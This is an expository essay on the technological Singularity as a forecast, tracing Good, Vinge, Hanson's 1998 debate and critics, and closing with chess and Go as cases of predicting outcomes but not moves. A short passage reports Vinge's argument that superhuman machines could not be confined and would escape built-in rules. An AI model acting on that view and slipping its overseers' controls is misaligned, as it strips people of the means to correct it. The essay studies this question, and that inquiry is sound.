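# The Singularity as a forecast, and the limits of prediction beyond a technological break

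## What the Singularity claims, and how a forecast is tested

The technological singularity, usually called "the Singularity", is a predicted change in human history after which, its proponents hold, present models of human affairs will fail. The predicted change is most often the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The idea goes back to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave it its name and its best-known form in the early 1980s.

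The Singularity is an odd forecast. Some proponents name the decade when the change will come, others hold that nobody can know anything about the world afterwards, and a few hold both views. Part of the confusion comes from the word itself. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature, from accelerating growth to a crisis caused by too much complexity, and noted that some critics wanted to drop the term.

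### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" first appeared in this sense in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend. Von Neumann, who died in 1957, had worked on quantum theory, game theory and the early computers. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. He wrote that these changes made humanity seem to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, beyond which the familiar way of life could not continue.

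That sentence is the only evidence, and it is in Ulam's words. He put quotation marks around the previous remark, about the chance that people might lose interest in science, but not around this one, and it is unclear which of the two men brought up the word "singularity". In the sentence, Ulam wrote that life could not go on as before, but he did not mention thinking machines or say that the future would be unpredictable.

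Von Neumann himself wrote about prediction in a 1955 essay for *Fortune* magazine, excerpted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*. He wrote that even smaller technological changes than those then in prospect transform political and social relationships in ways that are "not a priori predictable", and that most first guesses about them turn out wrong. He thought this was ordinarily true of technical change, even without a special break in history.

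The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a British statistician, in an article that many writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

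Good was partly answering people who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a human. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody should bother, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good (1966) granted that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, which would mean that human ability is not a natural stopping place. His argument doesn't imply that the future is unknowable, and he forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

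Vinge joined the two ideas and added a third. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His first attempt at the subject in print, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, was a short column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He drew his evidence from his own field, arguing that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they had to put a nuclear war in between, so that progress would be slow enough for the world to remain intelligible.

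In the 2001 interview, Vinge said that von Neumann's idea differed slightly from his own. He read von Neumann as expecting ordinary progress to become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable, while Vinge himself saw the creation of something smarter than human as the fundamental cause. The contrast is fair, though "unknowable" is Vinge's interpretation of Ulam's sentence. By 1983, the idea had three parts: an acceleration of change too great for the old way of life to survive, a feedback loop in the design of machines, and a limit to what people can understand in advance.

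### Three claims that people run together

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and defends one version of the Singularity idea, sorted these strands into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He attributed to each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The school of *accelerating change* holds that advances in technology help produce further advances, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future. People nonetheless expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. In its strong form, the school claims that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, from which a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Its chief advocate is Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who made the Singularity famous with curves that put dates on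 future technologies.

The core claim of the *event horizon* school, which Yudkowsky identified with Vinge, is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a world shaped by better minds will differ in kind from the present one. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of a superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what such an intelligence would do requires being at least as intelligent.

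The *intelligence explosion* is Good's loop, widened to include people who improve their own brains. Its strong claim is quantitative, and Yudkowsky states it by comparison with nuclear fission. The process dies out if each improvement in intelligence leads on average to less than one further improvement of similar size, and keeps growing if the average is above one. Progress would then happen at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and would produce minds far more intelligent than humans before it reached any physical limit.

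The core claims support one another. Someone who believes that technology builds on itself will more readily believe that smarter designers would speed it up and that the outcome would be strange. The strong claims, however, contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to describe the year 2099. That forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, which rules out any such description, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, on which the old curve should break upwards once the machines take over the design work. The last two claims also conflict, though less obviously, because anyone who predicts a very fast ascent ending in superintelligence is already describing something beyond the horizon.

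Someone can predict when the Singularity will happen without contradicting the claim that what follows is unpredictable. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the steady improvement of computer hardware to estimate roughly when greater-than-human intelligence would appear, then said that the old models must be discarded from that point on. The contradiction arises when people extrapolate the trend past that point. Vinge doesn't fit neatly into one school, because his essay also draws on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, and Sandberg counted him among the writers who use the word "Singularity" in several senses at once.

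Sandberg drew much the same three groups from his list of nine, and credited Nick Bostrom with noticing them in 1998. He called Vinge's group the *prediction horizon*, a point in the future beyond which, its proponents claim, nobody can forecast anything useful. That term is safer than "event horizon", which has an exact meaning in physics that does not quite fit.

### What a singularity is, and what a horizon is

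In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a formula gives no finite value. A simple example is 1/*x*, which grows without limit as *x* shrinks towards zero. It has no value at zero, but is defined everywhere else.

When such a point turns up in a physical theory, most scientists conclude that the theory has reached the limit of its range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) gives the example of Newtonian gravity, whose potential becomes infinite at a point particle, though no one believes that the infinity exists in nature. The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, gives a similar example from atomic physics. In the earliest model, electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun, and a quick calculation showed that they would radiate away their energy and crash into it in far less than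 a second, at zero distance and with infinite attraction. Physicists took this as a flaw in the model and spent some decades replacing it with quantum theory. Hut thinks forecasts of a technological singularity should likewise be read as a sign that some new regularity will set in, without showing what it will be.

A black hole has a singularity at its centre and an event horizon further out. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that a sufficiently massive star will collapse to a point of infinite density, the singularity. Stephen Hawking explained in *Roger Penrose Public Lecture* that the equations have no meaning at that point, so prediction fails there. The event horizon is the boundary within which no signal can reach an outside observer. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, it lies about three kilometres from the centre. Hawking compared crossing it to going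 over Niagara Falls in a canoe, where even a strong paddler can escape only before reaching the edge.

The theory still works at the horizon. Physicists can calculate what happens to a traveller who falls through, and she notices nothing in particular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she could not locate the boundary by any local measurement. Once across, however, she can no longer send word back. A distant observer sees her slow down, redden and fade, but never sees her cross. Because the horizon hides the centre, a failure of prediction there cannot affect anyone outside.

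Vinge's 1983 column thus took its image from the centre of the black hole, but the quality he wanted, that nobody can see in, belongs to the edge. Many later writers have switched between the two. Stewart Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, introduced the metaphor by describing the point where the laws of science break down, and a few paragraphs later placed the unknowable future "beyond the imagined event horizon". (He also reported that some enthusiasts had agreed on 2035, give or take a few years.) *Singularity*, an abstract on the science site Science 2.0, distinguishes an "infinite singularity" from a "horizon singularity" and points out that physicists themselves once confused the two.

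The two images support different conclusions. If the coming change is like a singularity, present theories of economies and societies will give no usable answer there, and forecasters need a better theory. If it is like an event horizon, those theories may still work, and only the observations are missing. But forecasters never have observations from the future, and people still predict next week tolerably well. Taken literally, then, the horizon image gives no reason to think that the time after superhuman intelligence is harder to foresee than any other time. That reason has to come from a separate argument, such as the one about minds cleverer than the forecaster's.

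Most growth curves contain no singularity, which is a problem for the mathematical image. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and stays finite at every date. A logistic curve starts out like an exponential but levels off at a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, however, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, so the formula becomes infinite at a finite date.

Hut's criticism blurs this distinction. He rejects technological singularities as cases of division by zero, but his leading example is Moore's law, which is exponential. His warning against extending a curve beyond its range is sound for exponentials too, but extending one gives a very large number, not infinity. Sandberg found few people, if any, who believe that progress will literally become infinite, and he complained that the word "singularity" had led others to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

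### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast is resolvable if its wording lets people who disagree about it now agree later on whether it came true. It needs an event an observer could recognise, a date or a probability (preferably both), and a way of judging the outcome that the parties accept in advance.

Von Neumann's record shows that even a rough date and probability make a forecast testable. Ulam said that his friend's forecasts of the political events leading to the Second World War, and of military events during it, were mostly "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come. Because this expectation had an approximate date and a high probability, Ulam could say that it was wrong and ask why. He suspected that von Neumann had relied too much on formal game theory.

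Vinge mentioned in 1993 that, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. A deadline that restarts each time the forecast is repeated can never pass, so Vinge gave calendar years.

Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine does well by these standards. It has a defined event, a deadline at the end of the twentieth century, and a probability of more than one half. The deadline passed without any such machine. A single miss at odds only a little better than even is weak evidence against a forecaster, since someone who makes many forecasts at 60 percent should be wrong on four in ten of them. The outcome was easy to judge only because no machine in 2000 came close to meeting the definition. If machines had far surpassed people at some intellectual activities but fallen short at others, readers who accepted Good's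 wording could still have disagreed about whether his forecast had come true.

A wager among physicists shows how much the outcome of a bet can depend on its terms. In 1991 John Preskill and Kip Thorne bet Hawking that a singularity could form without a horizon to hide it, which is called a naked singularity. Hawking conceded in 1997, according to a contributor to the forum thread *Cosmic censorship does it hold*, after Matthew Choptuik found that matter balanced exactly on the brink of forming a black hole can produce one. But Hawking still insisted that there was no "generic" way for it to happen, according to the newspaper report *A Bet on a Cosmic Scale, And a Concession, Sort Of*. In his Oxford lecture some twenty years later, he still called the conjecture that singularities are hidden behind horizons almost certainly true. A single exceptional case was enough to settle the bet but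 was not what Hawking cared about, so the parties agreed on who had won while still disagreeing about the physics.

Compared with these, the claim that the future will be unknowable is hard to test. Vinge told *Wired* in a 1995 interview, kept in Elon University's archive of predictions, that after the arrival of machines smarter than any human, things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Someone could put a date on the machines' arrival, but there is no event that an observer could watch for and record as "the future was unknowable". The claim has no date by which it should have come true, no probability, and no agreed way to settle it. If somebody's description of the later world proved accurate, a defender could call it luck, or reply that the real break had not yet come.

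The claim that the future after the Singularity is unpredictable can be made testable. Its defenders and critics would have to choose a marker for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, write a list of questions about the ten years after it, collect answers now, and agree that the claim fails if those answers beat a simple baseline, such as the assumption that nothing changes. The result would depend almost entirely on the questions, since it is much easier to predict whether the planets will keep to their orbits than what the new minds will find interesting. The two sides would therefore first have to agree on which parts of the future are supposed to be unknowable.

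## Vinge's 1993 essay: is the future after superhuman intelligence unknowable?

The claim that nobody can foresee the world after superhuman intelligence gained much of its influence from a short paper that Vinge presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. Vinge argued from the trend in computer hardware to this claim in a few steps, some much stronger than others.

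### From faster hardware to an "opaque wall"

Vinge began with four possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since only one had to succeed. All but the biological route depend on better hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. From that trend he concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

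Vinge expected Good's loop to make progress much faster once such minds did the research. He based this on an analogy with evolution, not a model of the process. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads by asking "what if", and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. By this analogy, machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals.

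Vinge drew his evidence that the old models would fail from science-fiction writers, as he had in his 1983 column. He said they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Even an interplanetary empire now seemed to belong to minds greater than their own.

Speed alone would not make the future unknowable. Vinge distinguished "weakly" superhuman minds, which are human-equivalent but run faster, from "strongly" superhuman ones, which are better in kind, though he found it hard to say precisely how. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog time. Events would move faster in a world of weakly superhuman minds, but people could hope to follow the reasoning eventually, because the thoughts would be of a human sort. Only strong superhumanity gives a reason to expect that they could not. The hardware trend is the best-supported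 part of the essay, but it is evidence mainly about speed, so it gives little support to the essay's most famous conclusion, that the future after superhuman intelligence is unknowable.

### The window and the sign of failure

As of October 2026, the window has about four years left. Vinge's forecast is better than most in this field because it has both a start and an end date, but he gave no probability, saying only that he would be surprised if the event fell outside the window. The event is also loosely defined. He wrote that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. If close teamwork between people and computers counts as superhuman intelligence, someone could argue that the event happened before the window opened. Vinge later recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 AI conference who thought that one version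 of the Singularity, a superhuman whole made up of people and their networks, had happened centuries ago.

Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Participants at an August 1992 workshop on machine intelligence had disagreed about how much computing power a brain contains. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most accepted an estimate by Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believe, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought there might never be a Singularity if the second minority was right, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds were. Hardware performance would instead begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could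 not automate the design work needed for further improvement.

This sign has a date and a mechanism, which makes it more specific than most prophecies. But Vinge didn't say which measure of hardware he meant, and the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of a single processor and the price of a calculation might not level off at the same time. A levelling off would have counted against his forecast, but continued growth would show only that this particular obstacle had not appeared.

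By 1998, Vinge had come to think that software was the most likely barrier. He proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that a software system's maximum possible effectiveness grows with the logarithm of its hardware's power, so each tenfold increase in power adds only the same fixed amount. He did not claim that the law was true, and he called his wording a bungle because it gave no measure of effectiveness. As a clue to the outcome, he suggested watching how programmers built large systems. If they kept using deterministic engineering, he would bet on failure. If they turned to non-deterministic methods borrowed from biology, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe as animals. Neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming line by line, fit part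 of that description.

In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) again listed the symptoms, without dates: large software projects that fail, hardware demand that falls behind Moore's law, and software too poor to support radical hardware research. He called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future that avoided catastrophe.

### What Vinge predicted anyway

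The 1993 essay makes many predictions, even though it is about the limits of prediction. Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs in the years before the Singularity. Truly productive work would belong to a steadily smaller elite, and the old forecasts of technological unemployment would finally come true. Radical ideas would become commonplace ever more quickly. He also predicted that nobody would stop the process, even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first.

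These predictions don't conflict with a prediction horizon, because they all concern events before it. The one about governments relies on ordinary reasoning about human rivalry, so a reader can dispute it, for instance by asking whether states have ever chosen not to build a weapon they could have built.

Vinge's predictions about the world after superhuman intelligence are harder to reconcile with the claim that it is unknowable. He wrote that the new minds would not be humanity's tools, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought it impractical to confine them, and asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because any rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able, and competition would favour machines without them. He considered human extinction possible. He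 also expected the new minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, so that pieces of a self could be copied and merged. He even wrote that the best guesses about the later world would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

Vinge had a method for making good guesses about this future, so he must have thought that some of it could be known. The essay is consistent if "unknowable" applies to what the new minds will want, discover and build, and not to general features of their situation, such as competition between rivals or the advantage of thinking faster. But the essay conflicts with the phrase "completely unknowable", which Vinge used in an interview with *Wired* two years later. He seems to have noticed the difficulty. In a September 1998 message, he said he liked to speculate about the world after the Singularity, usually after admitting that "I shouldn't have any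 business doing so".

### The 1998 discussion

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone. They included Good, Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, and Gunther Stent, a biologist who had predicted an end to progress. None of these seven sent comments, so the discussion lacked several of its most promising outside critics. Vinge replied to the thirteen people who did, and a public debate followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

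These commentators surprised Vinge. Most people who objected to his idea elsewhere doubted that anyone could build a machine with human abilities, but this group more often accepted that this was possible and disputed his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that Vinge had combined three separate claims: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the world afterwards would be unpredictable. He doubted the third even if the first two were true. He argued that it is a very strong claim because it means that knowledge of that world is impossible, as well as missing today. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since nobody could predict the effects of any present action. This objection applies to Vinge's own essay, in which he wrote that people are free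 to set the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge might be as hard to find as it is with an avalanche. In his replies, Vinge said that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several agents were competing, economic rationality would explain some of what they did. And because people would build the first superintelligence, they could influence its values, which would shape the world. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out what kind of world each would produce. This last argument is the most ambitious and the most fragile, because it assumes that the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom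 acknowledged that a serious mistake would invalidate it. Even without a mistake, he noted, it might be hard to calculate what arrangement of matter would best serve a given value, or to imagine living in the result.

Hanson criticized the analogy behind the wall, that posthumans will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. The analogy assumes a single scale of intelligence on which no creature can understand those well above it. Hanson thought there was instead one great threshold. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have already crossed the threshold. He added that groups of people understand things that no single member does. He thought the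 future was obscured by the usual "fog of possibilities" rather than by a wall.

The argument is good, but it concerns comprehension more than foresight. A general mind may be able to follow any idea that someone explains patiently enough, and still be unable to think of it first. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist who also sent comments, noted that understanding something does not necessarily make it predictable.

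Hal Finney, who had not commented but joined the email debate, used the animal analogy to argue that some prediction is possible. He wrote that insects have no understanding of people but do carry a model of the world. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live very well among people without predicting much about them. Humans might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans. (A chess player can similarly expect to lose to a stronger program without foreseeing its moves.) The comparison is less comforting than Finney made it sound, because fleas and cockroaches are the insects whose crude models happened to work, and even they could not foresee insecticide.

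Nielsen gave the most useful account of what "predictable" means. A forecaster can predict something whenever she has grounds for thinking some futures more likely than others. The outcome of the 1996 American presidential election was uncertain, but few informed people gave Bill Clinton and Bob Dole equal chances. Forecasters can also rule out some futures, such as one with faster-than-light signals, whatever minds arise. In 1982 physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that quantum mechanics forbids any device for copying an unknown quantum state. So people can discover limits on future technology long before they can build it. Nielsen conceded that such limits are perhaps not the most interesting ones, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions.

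Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured strong unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with an enormous amount of work going on outside its awareness, as happens in humans. Such a being would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible after a few more years of technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

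The weaker wording is easier to defend because it commits Vinge to much less. It is compatible with nearly everything that Bostrom, Finney and Nielsen thought predictable, and it leaves open how much less people would understand. Vinge did not settle on it, however. In 2005 he described what lies beyond the Singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", but three years later he told the technologist David Orban that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people. Orban published the interview after Vinge's death, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024).

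### Hanson's objection to the timing

Once Vinge had given up the literal meaning of "unknowable", Hanson thought the main question was timing. He wrote on 7 September that most thoughtful people would agree that if humanity's descendants survive and keep improving their technology for a billion years, they may create superhuman minds and a world that is very hard to picture now. Vinge's view was radical because he claimed that such minds would appear within a few decades and transform the world within a few years after that. His argument for that speed was still the analogy with evolution.

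Hanson read the analogy as a claim that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do. He objected that progress, if measured by economic growth, hasn't followed this pattern. Growth rates rose greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains ran no faster. And computer processors became enormously faster in the twentieth century without much increase in growth. The first point is a weak objection to Vinge, since it shows only that progress can also speed up for other reasons. The second is stronger. Finney answered that there might be a threshold. Computers still did a tiny share of the world's thinking, but on current trends they would do most of it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then, the trend might give a doubling time of about two years. That would be astonishing by ordinary standards, but much slower than a transformation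 in the "month or two (or a day or two)" that Vinge had mentioned in 1993.

Two other commentators doubted that faster thinking would be enough. Alexander Chislenko, who worked on software agents, imagined engineers who can model a small insect's mind today and will have a million times more processing power in forty years. Without better design methods, he wrote, they would have "a lot of very fast insects". Max More, a philosopher and founder of the Extropian movement, noted that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to produce anything smarter. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms.

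Vinge argued only by analogy for expecting a very fast transition, and told More that he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. On 15 September he ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very abrupt change first, arising from computing spread across many small connected devices, and no Singularity at all second, because people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson then gave up, having assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold a discussion together. He concluded that Vinge meant little more than that big changes will come when there are superhumans. Vinge had dramatic opinions about when and how fast those changes would come, but he treated them as separate from the concept and did not defend them at length.

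### Does the horizon recede?

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, was one of Hanson's invitees who sent no comment in 1998. In 2006 his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, argued against the idea of any special moment. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks almost vertical at the right-hand edge. If the chart is extended by ten years, the part that had looked vertical lies nearly flat, and the line now looks vertical at the new edge. People at any date on the curve would therefore see a singularity just ahead of them, which Kelly called a "traveling mirage."

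Kelly also argued that a change to a new level of organisation, such as the invention of language, looks abrupt only to those who live after it. He imagined a caveman at a campfire who tries without success to tell his friends that they are all talking. This argument is persuasive for changes that take many generations, but it gives no reason to think that people would fail to notice one that took a week.

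Tim Tyler, in *Against The Singularity*, made the objection without using curves. Different things become unpredictable at different distances, so there is no single horizon. Astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead, for example, but nobody can forecast the weather on a particular afternoon next year. The details of the far future have always been obscure, and the point at which they become obscure moves further off with each generation, so it does not correspond to any particular event. Tyler also thought that more data, better models and bigger computers were improving forecasts, and that this outweighed the world's growing complexity. Like Hut, he blamed a model's breakdown on the model itself, which is correct but does not help a forecaster who has no better one.

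Kelly and Tyler's account of what a traveller would see is consistent with the physics. *The event horizon is near*, a short note, points out that to an observer falling into a black hole, the horizon always appears to be further down. Moravec made a similar point to Vinge in 1982. He agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he thought the transition would be smooth and intelligible to anyone who took part in it. "I intend to ride that curve," he said. Vinge granted in his interview with Orban that his claims about unintelligibility might be moot if people became smarter during the transition.

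Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, also accepted part of Kelly's criticism, agreeing that exponential growth is smooth and that the Singularity is not a discrete event. But he argued that the same curve can have very different effects at different heights. When the early computer network Arpanet doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. A doubling from 10 million to 20 million looked identical on a logarithmic chart but changed far more lives. He preferred the image of an event horizon to that of an infinite point, and said that seeing past it was difficult but not impossible. He thus answers Kelly on whether anything important happens, but gives up the claim that prediction fails at a particular place.

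Vinge had already given a better reply on the Extropians list. On 19 September 1998, he wrote that he avoided the word "horizon" because it suggested the technological horizons of the past, which people could handle with the natural flexibility of the human mind. He expected the coming change to be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. The limit he described therefore depends on a change in who does the thinking, not on a fixed number of years or on where somebody ends a chart.

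People can ordinarily forecast further into the future as time passes, partly because forecasters move forward in time with the people they are forecasting and have the same kind of mind. Historians, economists and voters all rely on knowing what people want and how they reason, and that knowledge has stayed useful through every earlier change in technology. If minds of another kind made the important decisions, it might become useless at once, and a forecaster ten days before the change might do no better than one ten years before. Forecasters would then be unable to answer questions that depend on what the new minds choose, which are also the questions people would most want to ask.

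But the reply assumes that the change is fairly sudden. Tyler doubts that there is a single human level for machines to reach, since people differ widely in ability and jobs differ even more in their demands. He expects machines to take over gradually, one kind of work after another. Forecasters could then study slightly superhuman minds before they had to predict greatly superhuman ones, and might use the machines to help them, which is roughly what Moravec had in mind. Prediction would be hardest in the case Vinge feared most, a transition of less than a hundred hours with no obvious warning, because nobody would have time to study the intermediate machines or use their help.

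## Chess and Go programs: predicting the result without predicting the moves

Vinge ran into this limit on prediction as a writer, when he attempted something close to the story of the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character is brilliant, but can't write thoughts more brilliant than the author's own. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on advanced AI, opens with Vinge's account of the episode.

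Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could make those moves herself, and would be at least as strong. A weaker player therefore cannot predict every move, but she can predict, often with great confidence, that she will lose. This example is the main reply to the claim that nobody can know anything about a smarter mind.

### Why a weaker player cannot foresee the moves

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states a general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones when a task is too complicated for perfect play. This excludes very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence could not beat a careful child.

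Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to have proved a general version of this principle, that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives (Yampolskiy, 2019). But a commenter on Arbital's entry pointed out that a person could work through the program of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, on paper and get every move right. This would take far too long to be useful in a game, so the principle is about what people can foresee unaided and in time. Outside games, this kind of prediction is even harder, because anyone running a copy of a machine to predict it would have to feed the copy everything the original was going to observe.

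A chess player who cannot predict an opponent's exact move may still know something about it. If the opponent has 37 legal moves, a complete beginner can give each a probability of 1 in 37. That forecast is calibrated, meaning that events given a certain probability happen about that often, but it is useless. Yudkowsky, who by his own estimate played perhaps two games a year, thought he could do slightly better against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. He could expect a common opening move over an eccentric one, and rule out any move that would let him checkmate Kasparov on the next turn. Programs can predict better than that when they are stronger than the player whose moves they are predicting. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) describes the Maia project, which trains programs to predict the moves of human players at various skill levels.

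### A surprising move from a strong player

Suppose a chess player facing Deep Blue estimates, in each position, the probability that the program will make each legal move. Arbital describes a hypothetical second program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random with those probabilities. In any given position, the player's predictions of the next move are the same for both programs. But she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because random selection will sooner or later produce a blunder that Deep Blue would have avoided.

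She should also react in opposite ways to surprising moves from the two programs. Deep Blue picks the move it rates most likely to win, so if it makes a move she thought unlikely, it has rated that move above the one she considered best. She has probably missed something, and her prospects are worse than she believed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, she can assume that the randomly chosen move was a bad one and expect to win sooner.

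The difference arises because people cannot work out everything that follows from their own beliefs. A perfect reasoner with a probability for every move in every position could calculate the chances for the whole game from those numbers, and would not have the separate opinion about who will win that real players have. In what Arbital calls *Vingean uncertainty*, an observer becomes less sure of an agent's actions and surer of their outcome as the agent becomes more capable. Despite the name, the Arbital entry rejects Vinge's stronger claim that the smarter mind is unknowable.

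The best-known surprise of this kind came in Go in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Several professional commentators at first suspected that its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. AlphaGo itself estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose that move. It won the game, and the match by four games to one. An observer should have read the move as bad news for Lee if they already thought AlphaGo was the stronger player, and as good news if they thought it was weak.

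### How a rating becomes a forecast

The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess puts numbers on such expectations. Count a win as one point and a draw as half a point. A player's expected score in a game is then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is her rating minus her opponent's. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, a lead of 400 about 0.91, and a lead of 800 about 0.99. Behind these figures is a simple assumption, that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

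A match is easier to predict than a single game. If a player with a 400-point rating lead has a 10 in 11 chance of winning each game, and there are no draws, she will win a six-game match about 99 percent of the time. The forecaster does not need to know any of the moves, but the forecast gives very little detail. If the player has 37 legal moves on each of forty turns, it takes about 208 yes-or-no answers to specify the moves she played, compared with at most two to specify whether she won, drew or lost.

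The forecast also weakens as the gap between the players narrows, and the most famous match in computer chess was close. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, lost the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5, and drew 3–3 with another program, Deep Junior, in 2003. By Elo's formula, Kasparov's score in 1996 is typical of a lead of about 120 rating points, and Deep Blue's in 1997 of a lead of about 60. Six games are far too few to measure such differences, but none of these results suggests that a forecaster could have been confident beforehand. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would choose moves in order to win, but they could not infer from this that it would succeed.

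Ratings also measure players' past strength. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. *Chess and Informatics*, a university talk, records that he won the bet, although in the deciding match a program took a game from a master for the first time. Ten years later, programs were beating grandmasters. In 1968 Levy had a good idea of his own strength and the machines' strength, but he also had to judge how fast the machines would improve, which a table of past results does not show.

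### Knowing the goal

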